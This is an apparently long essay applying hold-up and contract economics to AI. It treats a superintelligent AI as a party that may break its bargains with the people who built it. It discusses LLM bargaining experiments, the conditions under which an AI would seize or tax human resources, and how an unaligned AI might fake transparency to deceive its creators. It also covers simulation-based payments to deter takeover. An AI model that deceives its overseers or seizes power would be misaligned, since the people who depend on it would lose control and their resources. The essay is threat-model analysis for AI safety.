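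Suppose that breaking one's word feels as bad as losing 10 kronor. In the model, a selfish buyer can then credibly promise 10 kronor more than they would otherwise offer. If the buyer also dislikes being ahead, and each krona of the gap feels as bad as losing a quarter of a krona, they can credibly promise up to 20 kronor more. But if a seller dislikes being behind, and each krona of the gap feels as bad as losing half a krona, they can raise the lowest offer they credibly insist on by only 5 kronor.

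After the handover, an AI would be in the buyer's position. The buyers in Stockholm kept their promises even though nobody could make them, apparently because they cared about fairness and keeping their word. People who threatened to shut down a valuable AI before the handover would be more like the sellers.

### An option that should have failed

*Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011) reports a much larger experiment, with 960 participants. It included the previous section's game, in which a seller can spend 8 to raise a product's value to one buyer from 10 to 22. Each pair played once, for euros. If either person declined to take part, the rates below count the pair as not investing.

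| Contract | Does theory predict investment? | Pairs in which the seller invested |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 22 of 53 (41.5%) |
| Fixed price of 15 | No | 15 of 64 (23.4%) |
| Option at 15, no new offers | Yes | 50 of 55 (90.9%) |
| Option at 15, new offers allowed | No | 43 of 64 (67.2%) |

The last row is the hardest for the theory to explain, and fairness alone doesn't explain it either. Hoppe and Schmitz argued that the standard models in which people care about each other's payoffs predict the same investment with a renegotiable option as without one, because in both cases the buyer sets the price after the seller has invested. Yet the renegotiable option raised investment by 26 percentage points, about half as much as the binding option did.

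Sellers didn't need to trust buyers much for adapting to make sense. Suppose a fraction p of buyers honor the price of 15, the rest offer nothing, and an unadapted product also sells for nothing. Adapting is then profitable on average if 15p is more than 8, which is true if 54 percent of buyers honor the price.

### Contracts as reference points

Hoppe and Schmitz suggested that their result might reflect Oliver Hart and John Moore's 2008 proposal that a contract acts as a reference point for what each side feels entitled to. An offer of 1 that is merely stingy without a contract may feel like cheating if the contract mentions a price of 15, even though the contract permits the offer.

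In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) tested the idea with 328 students in Zurich. Buyers chose between a rigid contract, which fixed the price, and a flexible one, which let the buyer pick a price later from a range. Sellers then competed for the contracts in an auction, which pushed both the fixed price and the bottom of the range down to about 40. Once sellers knew the price, they could do the job properly or badly. Doing it badly cost the seller an extra 5 and the buyer 40, so a seller who cared only about money would never do it.

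When production costs were low, sellers with rigid contracts did the job properly 94 percent of the time, for an average price of 41. Sellers with flexible contracts did so only 75 percent of the time, even though they received 51 on average. Their contracts allowed prices up to 140, so they had more reason to be disappointed. Theories based on a dislike of inequality predict worse performance under rigid contracts, because those contracts divided the gains less equally.

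The reference point depended on how the parties arrived at the terms. When the experimenters replaced the auction with prices drawn at random from the earlier auction results, there was significant bad work under rigid contracts too. People seem to have accepted a low price more readily if a market had set it. Terms that a developer dictated to an AI, or an AI to humanity, would not have that legitimacy.

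A contract can also influence a renegotiation without changing either side's disagreement payoff, as Bartling and Schmidt (2012), in *Reference Points in Renegotiations*, found.

*Hold-up, Asset Ownership, and Reference Points* (Hart, 2007) shows how anger could deter a hold-up. It assumes that a hold-up would outrage the victim, and that both sides would then do only what the contract strictly required. Suppose a machine costs 20 to make and is worth 100 to the buyer, neither side can trade with anyone else, and bad feeling would destroy a quarter of the surplus of 80. A hold-up then leaves 60, or 30 each if they split it equally. At a contract price of 60 each side earns 40, so neither attempts a hold-up. The same is true at any price between 50 and 70, because each side still earns more than 30.

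If the machine turns out to be worth 180, a hold-up would leave 120 to share. The seller could get 60 of that but earns only 40 at the contract price, so the agreement breaks down. If the bad feeling from a hold-up destroyed no value, only one price would prevent a hold-up at any given machine value, and almost any change in that value would lead to one.

Resentment therefore protects a contract only against moderate changes in the value of the deal, and only while the stronger side needs the other's willing cooperation. A superintelligent AI might change the value of nearly everything, and after the handover it wouldn't need human goodwill.

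### The same game between AI agents

Junwei Yao and colleagues repeated Hoppe and Schmitz's four treatments with language models in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol acted as sales and purchasing agents, each told to maximize its own side's profit. They played 96 business scenarios, such as the sale of a water treatment unit that the seller could adapt to one aquarium's tanks. Half the scenarios used the original numbers, in thousands of dollars, and half used numbers three times as large.

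Sellers adapted the product in all 288 games with a binding option and in none of the 288 games with a renegotiable one. No seller adapted without a contract either. Every buyer refused to sign a fixed-price contract. Yao and colleagues also tested whether a number alone would act as a reference point by mentioning 15 as a commonly quoted but non-binding price, and no seller adapted.

No seller adapted without a binding option, so the games couldn't show how buyers would treat a seller that did. Yao and colleagues therefore told separate buyer agents that the seller had already paid for the adaptation, and asked what they would do. None used the renegotiable option, and none offered more than 1 for a product worth 22, or 66 in the larger version. The sellers had correctly expected little from adapting, which cost 8 and which they thought would bring in, on average, at most 0.29 in extra revenue.

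The instruction to maximize profit might have caused these results, so Yao and colleagues ran another 1,152 games and left the instruction out of half of them. Sellers still adapted in every game with a binding option and in no others. This shows that the models didn't need an explicit instruction to bargain this hard. However, the prompts still described them as a company's agents, and one of the two wordings still described the payoffs as profit. A person who buys for an employer may also bargain harder than they would for themselves.

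### When the investor sets the price

The hold-up should disappear if the investor can set the price. Yao and colleagues tested this by making the buyer the investor and using a simple pricing program as the seller. In one scenario, a film studio could spend 0, 15, 30 or 45 on equipment that worked with only one supplier. Spending 30 was best because it raised the deal's value to the studio from 80 to 167.5. If the program set the price, it would leave the studio 0.5 however much the studio spent, so the studio should spend nothing. If the studio set the price, the program would accept 0.5, so the studio should spend 30 and earn 137.

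Opus and Sol invested the right amount in all 768 of their decisions. Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, nearly always invested nothing when the program had the power. But when they had the power themselves, Haiku gave up about a quarter of the profit it could have made and Luna about two thirds, largely because they offered the program far more than the minimum it would have accepted.

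The overpaying looks more like miscalculation than generosity. When the prompt included the lowest price the program would accept, Haiku stopped overpaying, and Luna's losses from overpaying fell by half.

### Calculation or a remembered rule

Language models are trained on a lot of economics writing, so they might reproduce the textbook answer without reasoning. In the original game, a seller could get the right answer by following either of two simple rules. The cost rule is to adapt if the option price exceeds the cost of adapting. The value rule is to adapt if the option price exceeds what the unadapted product is worth to the buyer. With a price of 15, a cost of 8 and an unadapted value of 10, the seller should adapt under both rules. Yao and colleagues chose new numbers for which one of the rules gives the wrong answer.

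In 16 scenarios, the cost rule gave the wrong answer. In one of them, the option price was 10 and the unadapted product was worth 14. The buyer would use the option even if the seller didn't adapt the product, so adapting it would only waste money. The models played 48 such games, and no seller adapted.

In another 16 scenarios the value rule gave the wrong answer. For example, adapting might cost 30 when the option price was 21, so the seller would win the sale but lose 9. Most of these games ended early because neither side could gain from the contract and at least one often declined to sign. Only 9 of the 48 games reached the seller's decision. Opus was the seller in all 9 and never adapted. Sol never faced that decision, so it might still be following the value rule.

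The tests couldn't cover the renegotiable option, because the theory predicts no investment under that contract whatever the price, so changing the numbers couldn't reverse the right answer. The models may have derived the result that a renegotiable option gives no protection, or reproduced it from their training data. The distinction hardly matters to a seller facing these buyers, because investing loses money either way. It matters more for predicting what a model would do in a situation that textbooks don't cover.

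Other experiments that Yao and colleagues summarize had mostly similar results. In 2025 Samuel Kirshner and colleagues had language models choose contracts for workers. The models chose enforceable incentives where people often relied on trust and voluntary bonuses, and reasoning models did so even more. In 2026, however, Bhavyesh Sajja and colleagues saw both efficient agreements and opportunistic breaches when models made supply contracts in ordinary language.

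### How much this reveals about a superintelligence

The buyer agents that learned the seller had already paid took nearly everything. An AI would be in roughly the same position once humanity had paid to build it. This is a bad sign for any plan that relies on an AI feeling bound by a price in an old contract, the way many people seem to. The most capable models in the study bargained exactly as selfish players would, which suggests that this feeling doesn't come automatically with intelligence.

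Still, the experiment differs considerably from a situation in which AI decides how to treat its makers. Each game was a single encounter between strangers, the prompts listed every payoff, and no real money changed hands. Opus and Sol were the only models in the main experiment, and they were playing for a client, not deciding what they owed to anyone. A person who bluffs at poker may still repay a loan, and a model that bargains hard over a water treatment unit might still treat its makers well. The human evidence has a similar weakness, because people who keep a promise that costs them a few dollars might not keep one with most of the world's wealth at stake.

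Hadfield and Koh warned in 2025 that results for one generation of models may not hold for the next. They cited tests of strategic economic reasoning in which the best model of 2024 did only 33 percent better than guessing. Two years later, Opus and Sol made the textbook choice at every step of the hold-up game.

Hadfield and Koh also pointed out that designers can choose an AI's preferences more freely than an employer can choose a human negotiator's. In the hold-up game, a company could use a sales agent that really would reject any offer below 15, unlike most of the students in Stockholm who made threats. A buyer who knew this would pay 15. But if the buyer's agent also refused to pay more than 1, the two agents would never agree. Hadfield and Koh worry that competition to build tougher negotiators could destroy the gains from trade.

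Yao and colleagues' agents saw only each other's moves and could not send messages, so they could not make promises. It would be more useful to know whether an AI keeps a promise when breaking it is profitable and safe. Researchers could easily test this by repeating the Stockholm experiment with language models and letting the buyer promise 80 before the seller invests.

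## Agreements kept without a court

A party that feels no obligation to honor an old bargain may still honor it to keep doing business. Economists call a bargain self-enforcing when each side keeps it because breaking it would lose them more in the future than they would gain now. Such an agreement doesn't require a judge or a stronger party that is fair. Much of what economists know about these agreements comes from studying foreign companies that invest in countries whose governments could take everything the companies build.

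### Foreign investors and host governments

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon described how a company's bargain with a host government changes after the company arrives. A government that wants a mine but can't build one offers generous terms. Once the company has built the mine, the company can't move it, and the government starts to ask for more. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000) reports that Vernon's last book summed up the host's attitude after entry as "What have you done for me lately?" *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes the company's assets as becoming hostages.

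Rich countries do this too. Thomas and Worrall (1990) point out in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* that Britain raised its basic tax rate on North Sea oil from 45 percent in 1978 to 75 percent in 1982. They also cite a count of at least 1,535 foreign-owned firms in 76 developing countries whose owners were forced to give them up between 1960 and 1976. But these firms held only about 4.4 percent of the foreign-owned capital in those countries, so even governments that seized some firms left most of that capital alone.

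Fear of punishment by the investors' home countries doesn't explain this restraint very well. In 1963 the United States suspended aid to Sri Lanka after it nationalized some American oil companies' facilities. Sri Lanka then nationalized nearly all the other foreign oil facilities, since it had already lost the aid. Formal protection also has a mixed record. *Government Corruption and Foreign Direct Investment Under the Threat of Expropriation* reports that, from 1990 to 2014, stronger protection for investors was associated with more expropriation where people saw the government as highly corrupt.

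### How the prospect of more investment protects a company

In Thomas and Worrall's model, a government refrains from seizing all of a company's output because it hopes to receive a share of future output. The company invests each year, and the government then either keeps an agreed share of the output or seizes all of it. If it seizes everything, the company never invests again. This threat can't restrain the government if both sides know which year will be the last. The government would seize everything in that year, so the company wouldn't invest in it. The government would then have nothing to lose by seizing everything the year before, and so on back to the start.

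Suppose, as in the first section's example, that investing i produces output of 20√i, so the efficient investment is 100 a year and yields 200. Let δ measure patience as the value today of one dollar that arrives next year, and suppose it is 0.9 for both sides. A payment of 20 a year forever is then worth 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200, exactly as much as the government could seize. The company can therefore invest 100 every year, pay the government 20 and keep a profit of 80. A less patient government would need a larger payment, and if δ were below 0.5, the company could not make that payment without losing money.

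The company can do better by delaying the government's payments, because money due in later years gives the government a reason to behave in all the years before. In the most profitable plan, the company starts small and pays the government nothing for five years.

| Year | Investment | Output | Government's share | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 128 | 0 | 87 |
| 2 | 51 | 142 | 0 | 92 |
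| 3 | 63 | 158 | 0 | 96 |
| 4 | 77 | 176 | 0 | 99 |
| 5 | 95 | 195 | 0 | 100 |
| 6 onward | 100 | 200 | 22 | 78 |

In the first year, the government could seize output of 128. The payments it expects from year six on are also worth 128 to it then, so it leaves the output alone. Each year those payments get closer and are worth more to the government, so the company can safely invest more. Governments often give new investors this kind of tax holiday.

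The company's prospects get worse even though nobody breaks the agreement. At the start its future profits are worth about 847, but by year six they are worth 783. Thomas and Worrall see this as a version of Vernon's obsolescing bargain that applies to factories as well as mines. Other researchers had doubted that it applied to factories. In the Mexican car industry, for example, local businesses came to depend on the foreign companies and lobbied for them.

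The company's threat never to come back is a weak point, because both sides would gain by starting again after a seizure. Thomas and Worrall also consider a milder punishment, in which the company returns on the terms worst for the government. In an example equivalent to this one, efficient investment then requires a δ of at least 0.71 instead of 0.5.

### Relational contracts between firms

Firms in the same country often rely on the prospect of future business too, even when they could go to court. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) defines relational contracts as informal agreements sustained by the value of the future relationship. These agreements can depend on facts that both firms can see but neither can prove, such as the quality of a part. The car-frame maker A.O. Smith relied on such agreements for more than fifty years as it invested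 in equipment specific to General Motors and other large customers.

Let R be the yearly surplus while the agreement lasts, A the yearly surplus from the best arrangement available after it breaks down, and r the interest rate. The agreement can last only if the two sides' combined temptation to cheat is no more than

(R − A) / r.

If R is 50, A is 30 and the interest rate is 10 percent, the agreement can survive a temptation of up to 200. If A rises to 45, the limit falls to 50. A better fallback can therefore destroy a good agreement, and Baker and colleagues show that even a mediocre market alternative may be enough.

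Who owns the factory affects how much a customer gains by breaking a promise to its supplier. Suppose the supplier makes a part that is worth 100 to the customer and 40 to anyone else, and the customer has promised to pay 90 for good work. If the customer owns the factory, it already owns the part, so it saves the whole 90 by breaking its promise. If the supplier owns the factory, the customer still has to buy the part. If they split the gains evenly, the price is 70, so the customer saves only 20. But a supplier that owns the factory may waste effort making the part more attractive to other buyers to raise the price.

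Halonen-Akatwijuka (2002), in *Reputation And The Allocation Of Ownership*, found that joint ownership, which would be the worst choice for a single deal, can work best in a long relationship if the amount invested doesn't respond much to incentives. Under joint ownership, the parties lose a great deal if the relationship breaks down, which discourages cheating, although the gain from cheating is also largest.

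A court that can enforce only part of a bargain may still help the parties keep the rest. Itoh and Morita (2009), in *Formal Contracts, Relational Contracts, and the Holdup Problem*, consider a product that becomes less valuable to other buyers once the seller adapts it for one. Suppose adapting it costs 10 and lowers its value to others from 50 to 30. If the buyer informally promises 60, he can break the promise once the product is adapted and get it for 30, saving 30. If a written contract fixes a price of 50 and the buyer informally promises only the last 10, breaking the promise saves him just 10. People who deal with an AI while courts still work could likewise put as much of the bargain as possible into an enforceable contract, and rely on the AI's interest in future dealings only for the rest.

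### Paying in installments

Companies also hold back part of an investment so that they have something left to offer. When Imperial Oil resumed a canceled tar sands project in Canada, it split the work into six stages. One executive explained that the company wanted to be sure "the incentives are still there".

Pitchford and Snyder (2004), in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, examine how much investment an agreement can support without a court when the buyer can take all the benefit without paying. In their model, the seller invests a little, the buyer repays it, and the seller invests a little more. If the buyer fails to repay, the seller stops investing. After each round, the relationship may also end for an unrelated reason.

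Their numerical example is the first section's example in different units. With a 10 percent chance that the relationship ends after each round, the first five installments are about 20, 11, 7.5, 5.4 and 4.1. Total investment approaches 81 if the relationship lasts, compared with an efficient level of 100, and the expected surplus is 90 percent of the maximum. The installments have to shrink because the buyer repays each one only to secure later ones, and the total still to come falls with each round.

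There also can't be a known last installment, for the same reason that a foreign investor's relationship with a government can't have a known last year. If checking each round's progress had a fixed cost, the agreement would collapse in the same way, because eventually an installment would be too small to justify the check. Pitchford and Snyder think a little generosity might prevent this, such as a builder's willingness to hammer in the last nail for free.

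In the model of Che and Sákovics, the investor can also add to an investment later, but bargaining, rather than repayment, discourages it from investing too little. If the investor skimps today, the other party expects it to make up the shortfall tomorrow and holds out for nearly as much as it would have got from the full investment. The investor therefore bears most of the loss from skimping. This works only if the investor's share of the value covers its costs, so it doesn't help an investor whose partner can take everything.

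AI developers already invest in stages, and an AI that wanted more computing power might work well for its owners to get it. But developers' spending has been growing, while the installments in Pitchford and Snyder's model shrink. Those installments also don't make the buyer less dependent on the seller, whereas each addition to an AI's abilities might make it less dependent on people. One large training run could take it past the handover. The AI would then need no more installments from people, and the model gives no reason to expect it to repay the last one.

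### Sanctions and rival AIs

Thompson applies similar reasoning to a superintelligent AI that gives no weight to human welfare. The AI wants zinc, perhaps to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. Thompson considers four cases, with humans having less power in each successive case.

In the mildest case, humans can still punish theft with fines, limits on electricity or the loss of a bond. The AI would rather steal than pay, but would rather pay than be punished for stealing, so it trades if it expects punishment. If a theft costs people 50 and stopping it costs 30, they will stop it. If stopping it costs 80, they will put up with the theft, and an AI that foresees this will steal.

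Next, suppose that no government can punish the AI but other AIs are equally strong. If one AI takes everything, people can move some of their production to a rival's territory. The local AI may then prefer to take little enough that they stay. This resembles competition between towns for residents. Thompson has to assume that the rival would take less, which would fail if the AIs colluded. He also has to assume that people can bring something valuable with them, such as their skills, since they couldn't move an asset like a zinc mine.

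### A monopolist with an interest in human output

In the third case, people have nowhere to go. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in its subjects' output, because they produce less if it takes too much. The AI can take everything once, or tax people moderately and let them keep producing.

Let S be the AI's gain from taking everything once, T its gain per period from a moderate tax, and s its gain in each period after it has taken everything. Taxing forever is worth

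T + δT + δ²T + … = T / (1 − δ).

Taking everything now and the little that people produce afterward is worth

S + δs / (1 − δ).

The AI therefore prefers to tax if T/(1 − δ) is at least as large as S + δs/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δ(S − s), or

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

The same condition determines whether an AI with rivals will skim, where s is its gain per period after people have left. Thompson assumes that S > T > s. In an invented example, S is 100 and s is 5.

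| AI's gain per period from a moderate tax (T) | Patience required (δ) |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.99 |
| 5 or less | No δ below 1 is enough |

Thompson expects an AI to be very patient, because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. But its patience also depends on how fast it could grow its resources. If it could double them every year, a unit today would be worth two next year, so its δ would be only 0.5 and it would take everything even when T is 40. When T is 6, it would take everything if its resources could grow by much more than 1 percent a year. It might also be impatient if it expected a rival or a successor to displace it. An AI with a 40 percent chance of losing control each year would have a δ of at most 0.6, however long it could live.

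If the AI is patient enough, it might even limit its own power, for example by announcing a fixed tax rate so that people produce more. Rulers have sometimes done this. But the AI would keep to the limit only as long as the condition above held.

A taxed population may still be badly off. Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave people, but argues that it would feed, educate and heal them if that made them more productive. This incentive rules out pointless cruelty, but it doesn't protect anyone whose care costs more than they produce.

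### Payment in advance

The fourth case also removes the AI's long-term interest. The AI has one chance to take what it wants, perhaps because many AIs are competing for the same people. Anyone who produces a surplus will lose it, so people produce only enough to live on. Thompson bases this case on Peter Leeson's study of bandits in precolonial west central Africa, who could rob producers but not steal goods that nobody had made yet. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay people before they produce it.

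The AI will pay in advance if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. Suppose the zinc is worth 50 to it after the cost of paying, and it could gain 40 by ignoring people and using its time elsewhere. It will pay if it values a unit at delivery at least 0.8 times as much as a unit now. Otherwise it will leave people to live at subsistence.

In the model, the game ends when people deliver the zinc. In practice, the AI could take back any savings after the delivery, so paying people in food would be safer than paying them in money. The threat not to work also works only if the AI can't force people to work.

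People who build an AI provide the chips, electricity and research first and expect their return later.

### Nothing for past spending

The amount people spent to build the AI doesn't affect whether it shows restraint, because the AI compares what it could take now with what people will produce later. Similarly, a foreign company recovers its old investment only because the government wants new investment, but the company can make its next investment elsewhere. People under a monopolist AI can't go elsewhere, so the AI only needs to leave them enough to keep them working.

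Past spending can even make an agreement harder to sustain. If it left people with more worth seizing, raising S from 100 to 200, the patience required of the AI (δ) would rise from 0.63 to 0.82 with T at 40. Spending that made people more productive in the future could help, because it would raise T. With T at 60 and S at 100, the AI would need a δ of only 0.42.

The people who benefit might not be the ones who paid. An engineer whose work the AI still needs might do well without having invested in it, while a pension fund that bought shares in the AI's developer would have nothing more to offer. For the fund to get its money back, the AI would need a reason to repay it other than future dealings.

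### Would human output still be worth having?

All of this assumes that the AI is better off with people who keep producing than without them. Thompson defends the assumption with the theory of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI could make either 100 units of zinc or 1,000 units of engineering designs, while a person could make either one unit of zinc or a tenth of a unit of designs. To make one unit of zinc, the AI gives up 10 units of designs, while the person gives up only a tenth of a unit. The AI therefore gains by trading for zinc whenever people will accept less than 10 units of designs per unit.

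The comparative-advantage argument is correct if people keep the land and energy they use, but it takes that for granted. An AI that can take those resources has to consider what else it could do with them. Thompson cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that an AI might simply take them, but the argument doesn't rule this out.

Suppose a group of people use some land and energy to produce 10 units a year and need 4 to live, so the AI can tax away at most 6. If machines on the same land could produce 50 for the AI, then s is 50 and T is 6. The condition would require a δ of 94/50, or 1.88, but δ cannot exceed 1. This is true even if the AI has much better things to do with its own time than dig zinc. It would give that job to cheap machines, so the relevant comparison would be between the machines and the people who need the same land.

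Human work might remain worth having for some time after the handover, while robots were still scarce or people knew things the AI had not yet learned. It might remain worth having for longer if people used few of the resources the AI wanted. Some AIs might not want people's resources at all. Thompson suggests that people could pay such an AI not to harm them by accident, for example through pollution, though it is hard to pay an AI that wants nothing from people.

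Thompson's argument from patience works only if T is greater than s. If people's land and energy would be worth more to the AI with the people gone, a patient AI has a stronger reason to take those resources than an impatient one, because it cares more about the later years when it could use them.

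## An AI that repays as a matter of policy

If an AI wants nothing more from people, the prospect of future dealings gives it no reason to repay them. But some decision theorists, who study how a rational agent should choose, think an agent can have a reason to repay a benefit it has already received in full. Their standard example is a hold-up in a desert.

### A ride out of the desert

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a man whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver and promises her a large reward, payable on arrival, if she takes him home. But he never does anything he believes will be worse for him, and once he is home, paying her would be worse for him, so he knows he wouldn't pay. He can't lie convincingly, so the driver can tell, and she leaves him there for the night.

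Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) present a version with higher stakes in *Functional Decision Theory*. Their traveler will die without a ride, which they count as a loss of $1,000,000, and the driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in town. The driver can't enforce a promise to pay once they arrive, but she detects lies with 99 percent accuracy.

The ride is the driver's sunk investment. She can stop and put the passenger out along the way, but once they reach town she has nothing left to withhold. Her disagreement payoff is zero and the passenger has all the bargaining power, so her share, s, is zero in the first section's model. If she foresees this, she won't invest, which hurts the passenger far more than it hurts her.

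### Why some passengers get the ride

An agent that follows causal decision theory compares what each available act would cause. In town, paying would cost the passenger $1,000 and cause nothing good, because refusing can't put anyone back in the desert. A causal agent therefore refuses. It knows this in advance, so it can't honestly promise to pay. An agent that follows evidential decision theory chooses the act that would be the best news, and it also refuses. The passenger already knows that the ride succeeded, so the only news from paying would be the loss of $1,000.

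Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory, in which an agent treats its choice as the output of a fixed procedure. As Topper (2020) notes in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, such a procedure always gives the same output for the same input. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world give the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other. In the same way, the passenger's reasoning in town matches the driver's forecast of it, insofar as she forecasts well. The agent therefore chooses the output that would work out best wherever it appears, including in the driver's forecast. If that forecast is accurate, a passenger who would refuse to pay dies in the desert, while one who would pay lives and loses $1,000, so the agent pays.

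Updateless decision theory, an earlier proposal by Wei Dai, reaches the same result in a slightly different way. The agent works out the best policy for every situation it might face, and doesn't revise that policy when it learns which situation it is in. An agent of either kind is a policy-level reasoner, meaning that it follows the best general policy even when the act no longer benefits it.

The driver doesn't have to be nearly as perceptive as in the example. Suppose she is 75 percent accurate, in the sense that she takes 75 percent of the passengers who would pay and 25 percent of those who wouldn't.

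| Driver's accuracy | Expected gain if the passenger would pay | Expected gain if the passenger would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | $989,010 | $10,000 |
| 75% | $749,250 | $250,000 |
| 51% | $509,490 | $490,000 |
| 50% | $499,500 | $500,000 |

Paying is the better policy even if the driver predicts only slightly better than a coin toss, because the fare is small compared with a life. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, likewise noted that a driver fairly good at reading faces would be enough. If she were only guessing, a policy of paying would not make rescue more likely.

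A causal agent stranded in the desert would gladly sign a binding contract to repay its rescuer if offered one, and an agent that reasons about policies repays as though it had signed that contract.

### From the passenger to the AI

With AI, the creators are the driver and the AI is the passenger. The ride is their decision to build it, or to let it grow past the point where they can stop it. Since they can't force the AI to repay them afterward, they have to predict beforehand whether it will.

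Let a be the chance that they go ahead if the AI is one that would repay, and b the chance that they go ahead if it is one that wouldn't. The AI gains V from being built and gives up R if it repays. Repaying is then worth a(V − R) on average as a policy, and not repaying is worth bV. A policy-level reasoner that cares only about its own goals will repay if

a(V − R) ≥ bV.

Dividing both sides by aV and rearranging gives

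R/V ≤ 1 − b/a.

The right-hand side is the largest share of its gain that the AI would give back. When a is 0.9, this share depends on b as follows.

| Chance of building an AI that wouldn't repay (b) | Largest share the AI would repay |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.6 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 67% |
| 0 | 100% |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured a or b for a real developer. But they show that creators who would build either kind of AI have no claim on a policy-level reasoner. For the driver in the desert, a is 0.99 and b is 0.01, so her passenger would accept a fare of almost $990,000.

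Creators have to be more reluctant to build AI that wouldn't repay than AI that would. General reluctance doesn't help, since the ceiling is 11 percent whether their chances of building the two kinds are 0.08 and 0.09 or 0.8 and 0.9. Rivalry among developers makes it harder to be selective.

The AI also needn't pay the full ceiling. If its creators would settle for 5 percent, it has no reason to offer 11 percent. And the ceiling may be too low to cover what they spent. Suppose V is 1,000 and the AI costs 100 to build. With b at 0.8, the AI would repay up to 111. If b rises to 0.85, the ceiling falls to 56, and the creators lose money even if the AI repays the full amount.

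### Creators who can't tell the difference

Soares argued in 2022 that people shouldn't expect to get much this way. On his account, such an agent repays only because being a repayer gets it more of what it wants. Suppose creators study an AI they only partly understand, decide there is an even chance that it will give them half the universe, and launch it because the next AI looks worse. They would also have launched an AI that planned to keep everything, because they couldn't have told the two apart. Keeping everything therefore doubles the AI's share without lowering its chance of being launched.

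So b is the chance that the creators would have launched this particular AI even if its policy had been to keep everything, not the proportion of AIs that turn out badly. Developers might be good at choosing safe-looking designs in general and still have no claim on an AI that fooled them.

An AI that would repay its creators has a reason to make its thinking clear enough for them to see what it will do. But an AI that wouldn't repay has a reason to fake this clarity, so the creators have to be able to tell the difference. They would also have to specify the repayment precisely enough that the AI couldn't hand over something worthless. Soares thought that people who could do all this could probably build an AI that shared their values, and would have no need to bargain with one that didn't. He may well be right, but checking what an AI will do could turn out to be easier than choosing what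 it wants. In that case, a bargain might help people who could only do the checking.

Yudkowsky and Soares later made a fuller case in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online material for their book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They first consider whether an AI might keep its word out of honor. In their view, people have a sense of honor because a good reputation brings benefits in the distant future, and evolution could more easily produce a general distaste for cheating than a talent for judging when cheating is safe. They doubt that AI training would happen to produce the same distaste. Human honor has also often failed when one side became much stronger, as when Europeans broke treaties with Native Americans who could no longer resist. They acknowledge that some Europeans mostly kept their treaties, and that many rulers have generously rewarded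 the people who backed them.

Next, they consider whether an AI without honor would have a practical reason to keep its word, and compare the creators to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. A buyer who thinks nine cars in ten work would expect to gain $1,000. But suppose the salesmen can tell who knows about cars, and sell working cars to mechanics and broken ones to everybody else. An ordinary buyer then loses $8,000, however many good cars are on the lot. Similarly, an AI might keep its promises only to those who could have caught it lying, and humans aren't among them.

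Two superintelligent AIs might each be able to check what the other would do. In research that Yudkowsky and Soares's institute published in 2014, programs read each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray. One program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Although this rule looks circular, the researchers proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. Another program, PrudentBot, also cooperates with opponents that provably cooperate with it, but it betrays those that would cooperate with any program. Creators who would launch any AI, whether or not it would repay them, are in the same position as the opponents PrudentBot betrays.

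The creators need to know what the AI will do once it becomes a superintelligence, and reading its present thoughts would not be enough to establish that. A young AI might make a sincere promise and be wrong about its later self, much as most adults don't feel bound by what they promised at the age of four. It could offer tools for checking its intentions, but the creators would then have to check the tools. An AI that could design robust safeguards for them could also design ones it knew how to get around.

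### Small repayments and imperfect checks

Still, creators don't need to read an AI perfectly. Any difference between a and b supports some repayment, and a very small repayment might be enough to keep people alive. In the discussion of *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi 2024), Ryan Greenblatt guessed that a hundred-millionth of an AI's expected resources would suffice for that. If R/V is that small, b has to be only one part in a hundred million lower than a. A careful inspection would very likely make at least that much difference.

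Soares answers that a superintelligence could look back and find out whether the inspection had depended on its policy. A passenger who noticed that the driver never looked at his face would have no reason to pay her, even if most drivers do look.

For example, suppose that nine developers in ten launch their AI with a chance of 0.9 whatever its policy is. The tenth can tell whether an AI would repay, and launches it with a chance of 0.9 if it would and never if it wouldn't. On average, a is 0.9 and b is 0.81, so an AI that had to treat all developers alike would repay up to 10 percent. But an AI that can tell the developers apart does better by repaying only the tenth.

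Imperfect checks therefore help most when their errors are random and the AI can't discover them later. If the errors come from checking the wrong thing, the AI may be able to discover this from the developer's records. Soares expected that an AI with a star system at stake would make the effort to look. This is speculative, but a developer would be unwise to rely on a superintelligence failing to work out how the developer made its decision.

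### Paying an AI through simulations

Matolcsi's own proposal doesn't require the creators to understand their AI at all. Suppose a civilization like ours aligns its AI and comes to control a large part of the universe. It could run many convincing simulations of societies about to build AI, and watch what the unaligned AIs do. An AI that took over its simulated world but left the people on Earth alive and free would receive ten real planets, while one that harmed them would get, at best, a server to run on.

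A real AI that had just taken over wouldn't know whether it was in one of these simulations. Let p be the probability that it is. Sparing people costs it one planet if its world is real and earns it ten if its world is a simulation, so an AI that wants as many planets as possible should spare them if

10p > 1 − p,

which means that p must be more than 1/11, or about 9 percent. A causal agent could accept this argument too, since it concerns payments the agent may still receive.

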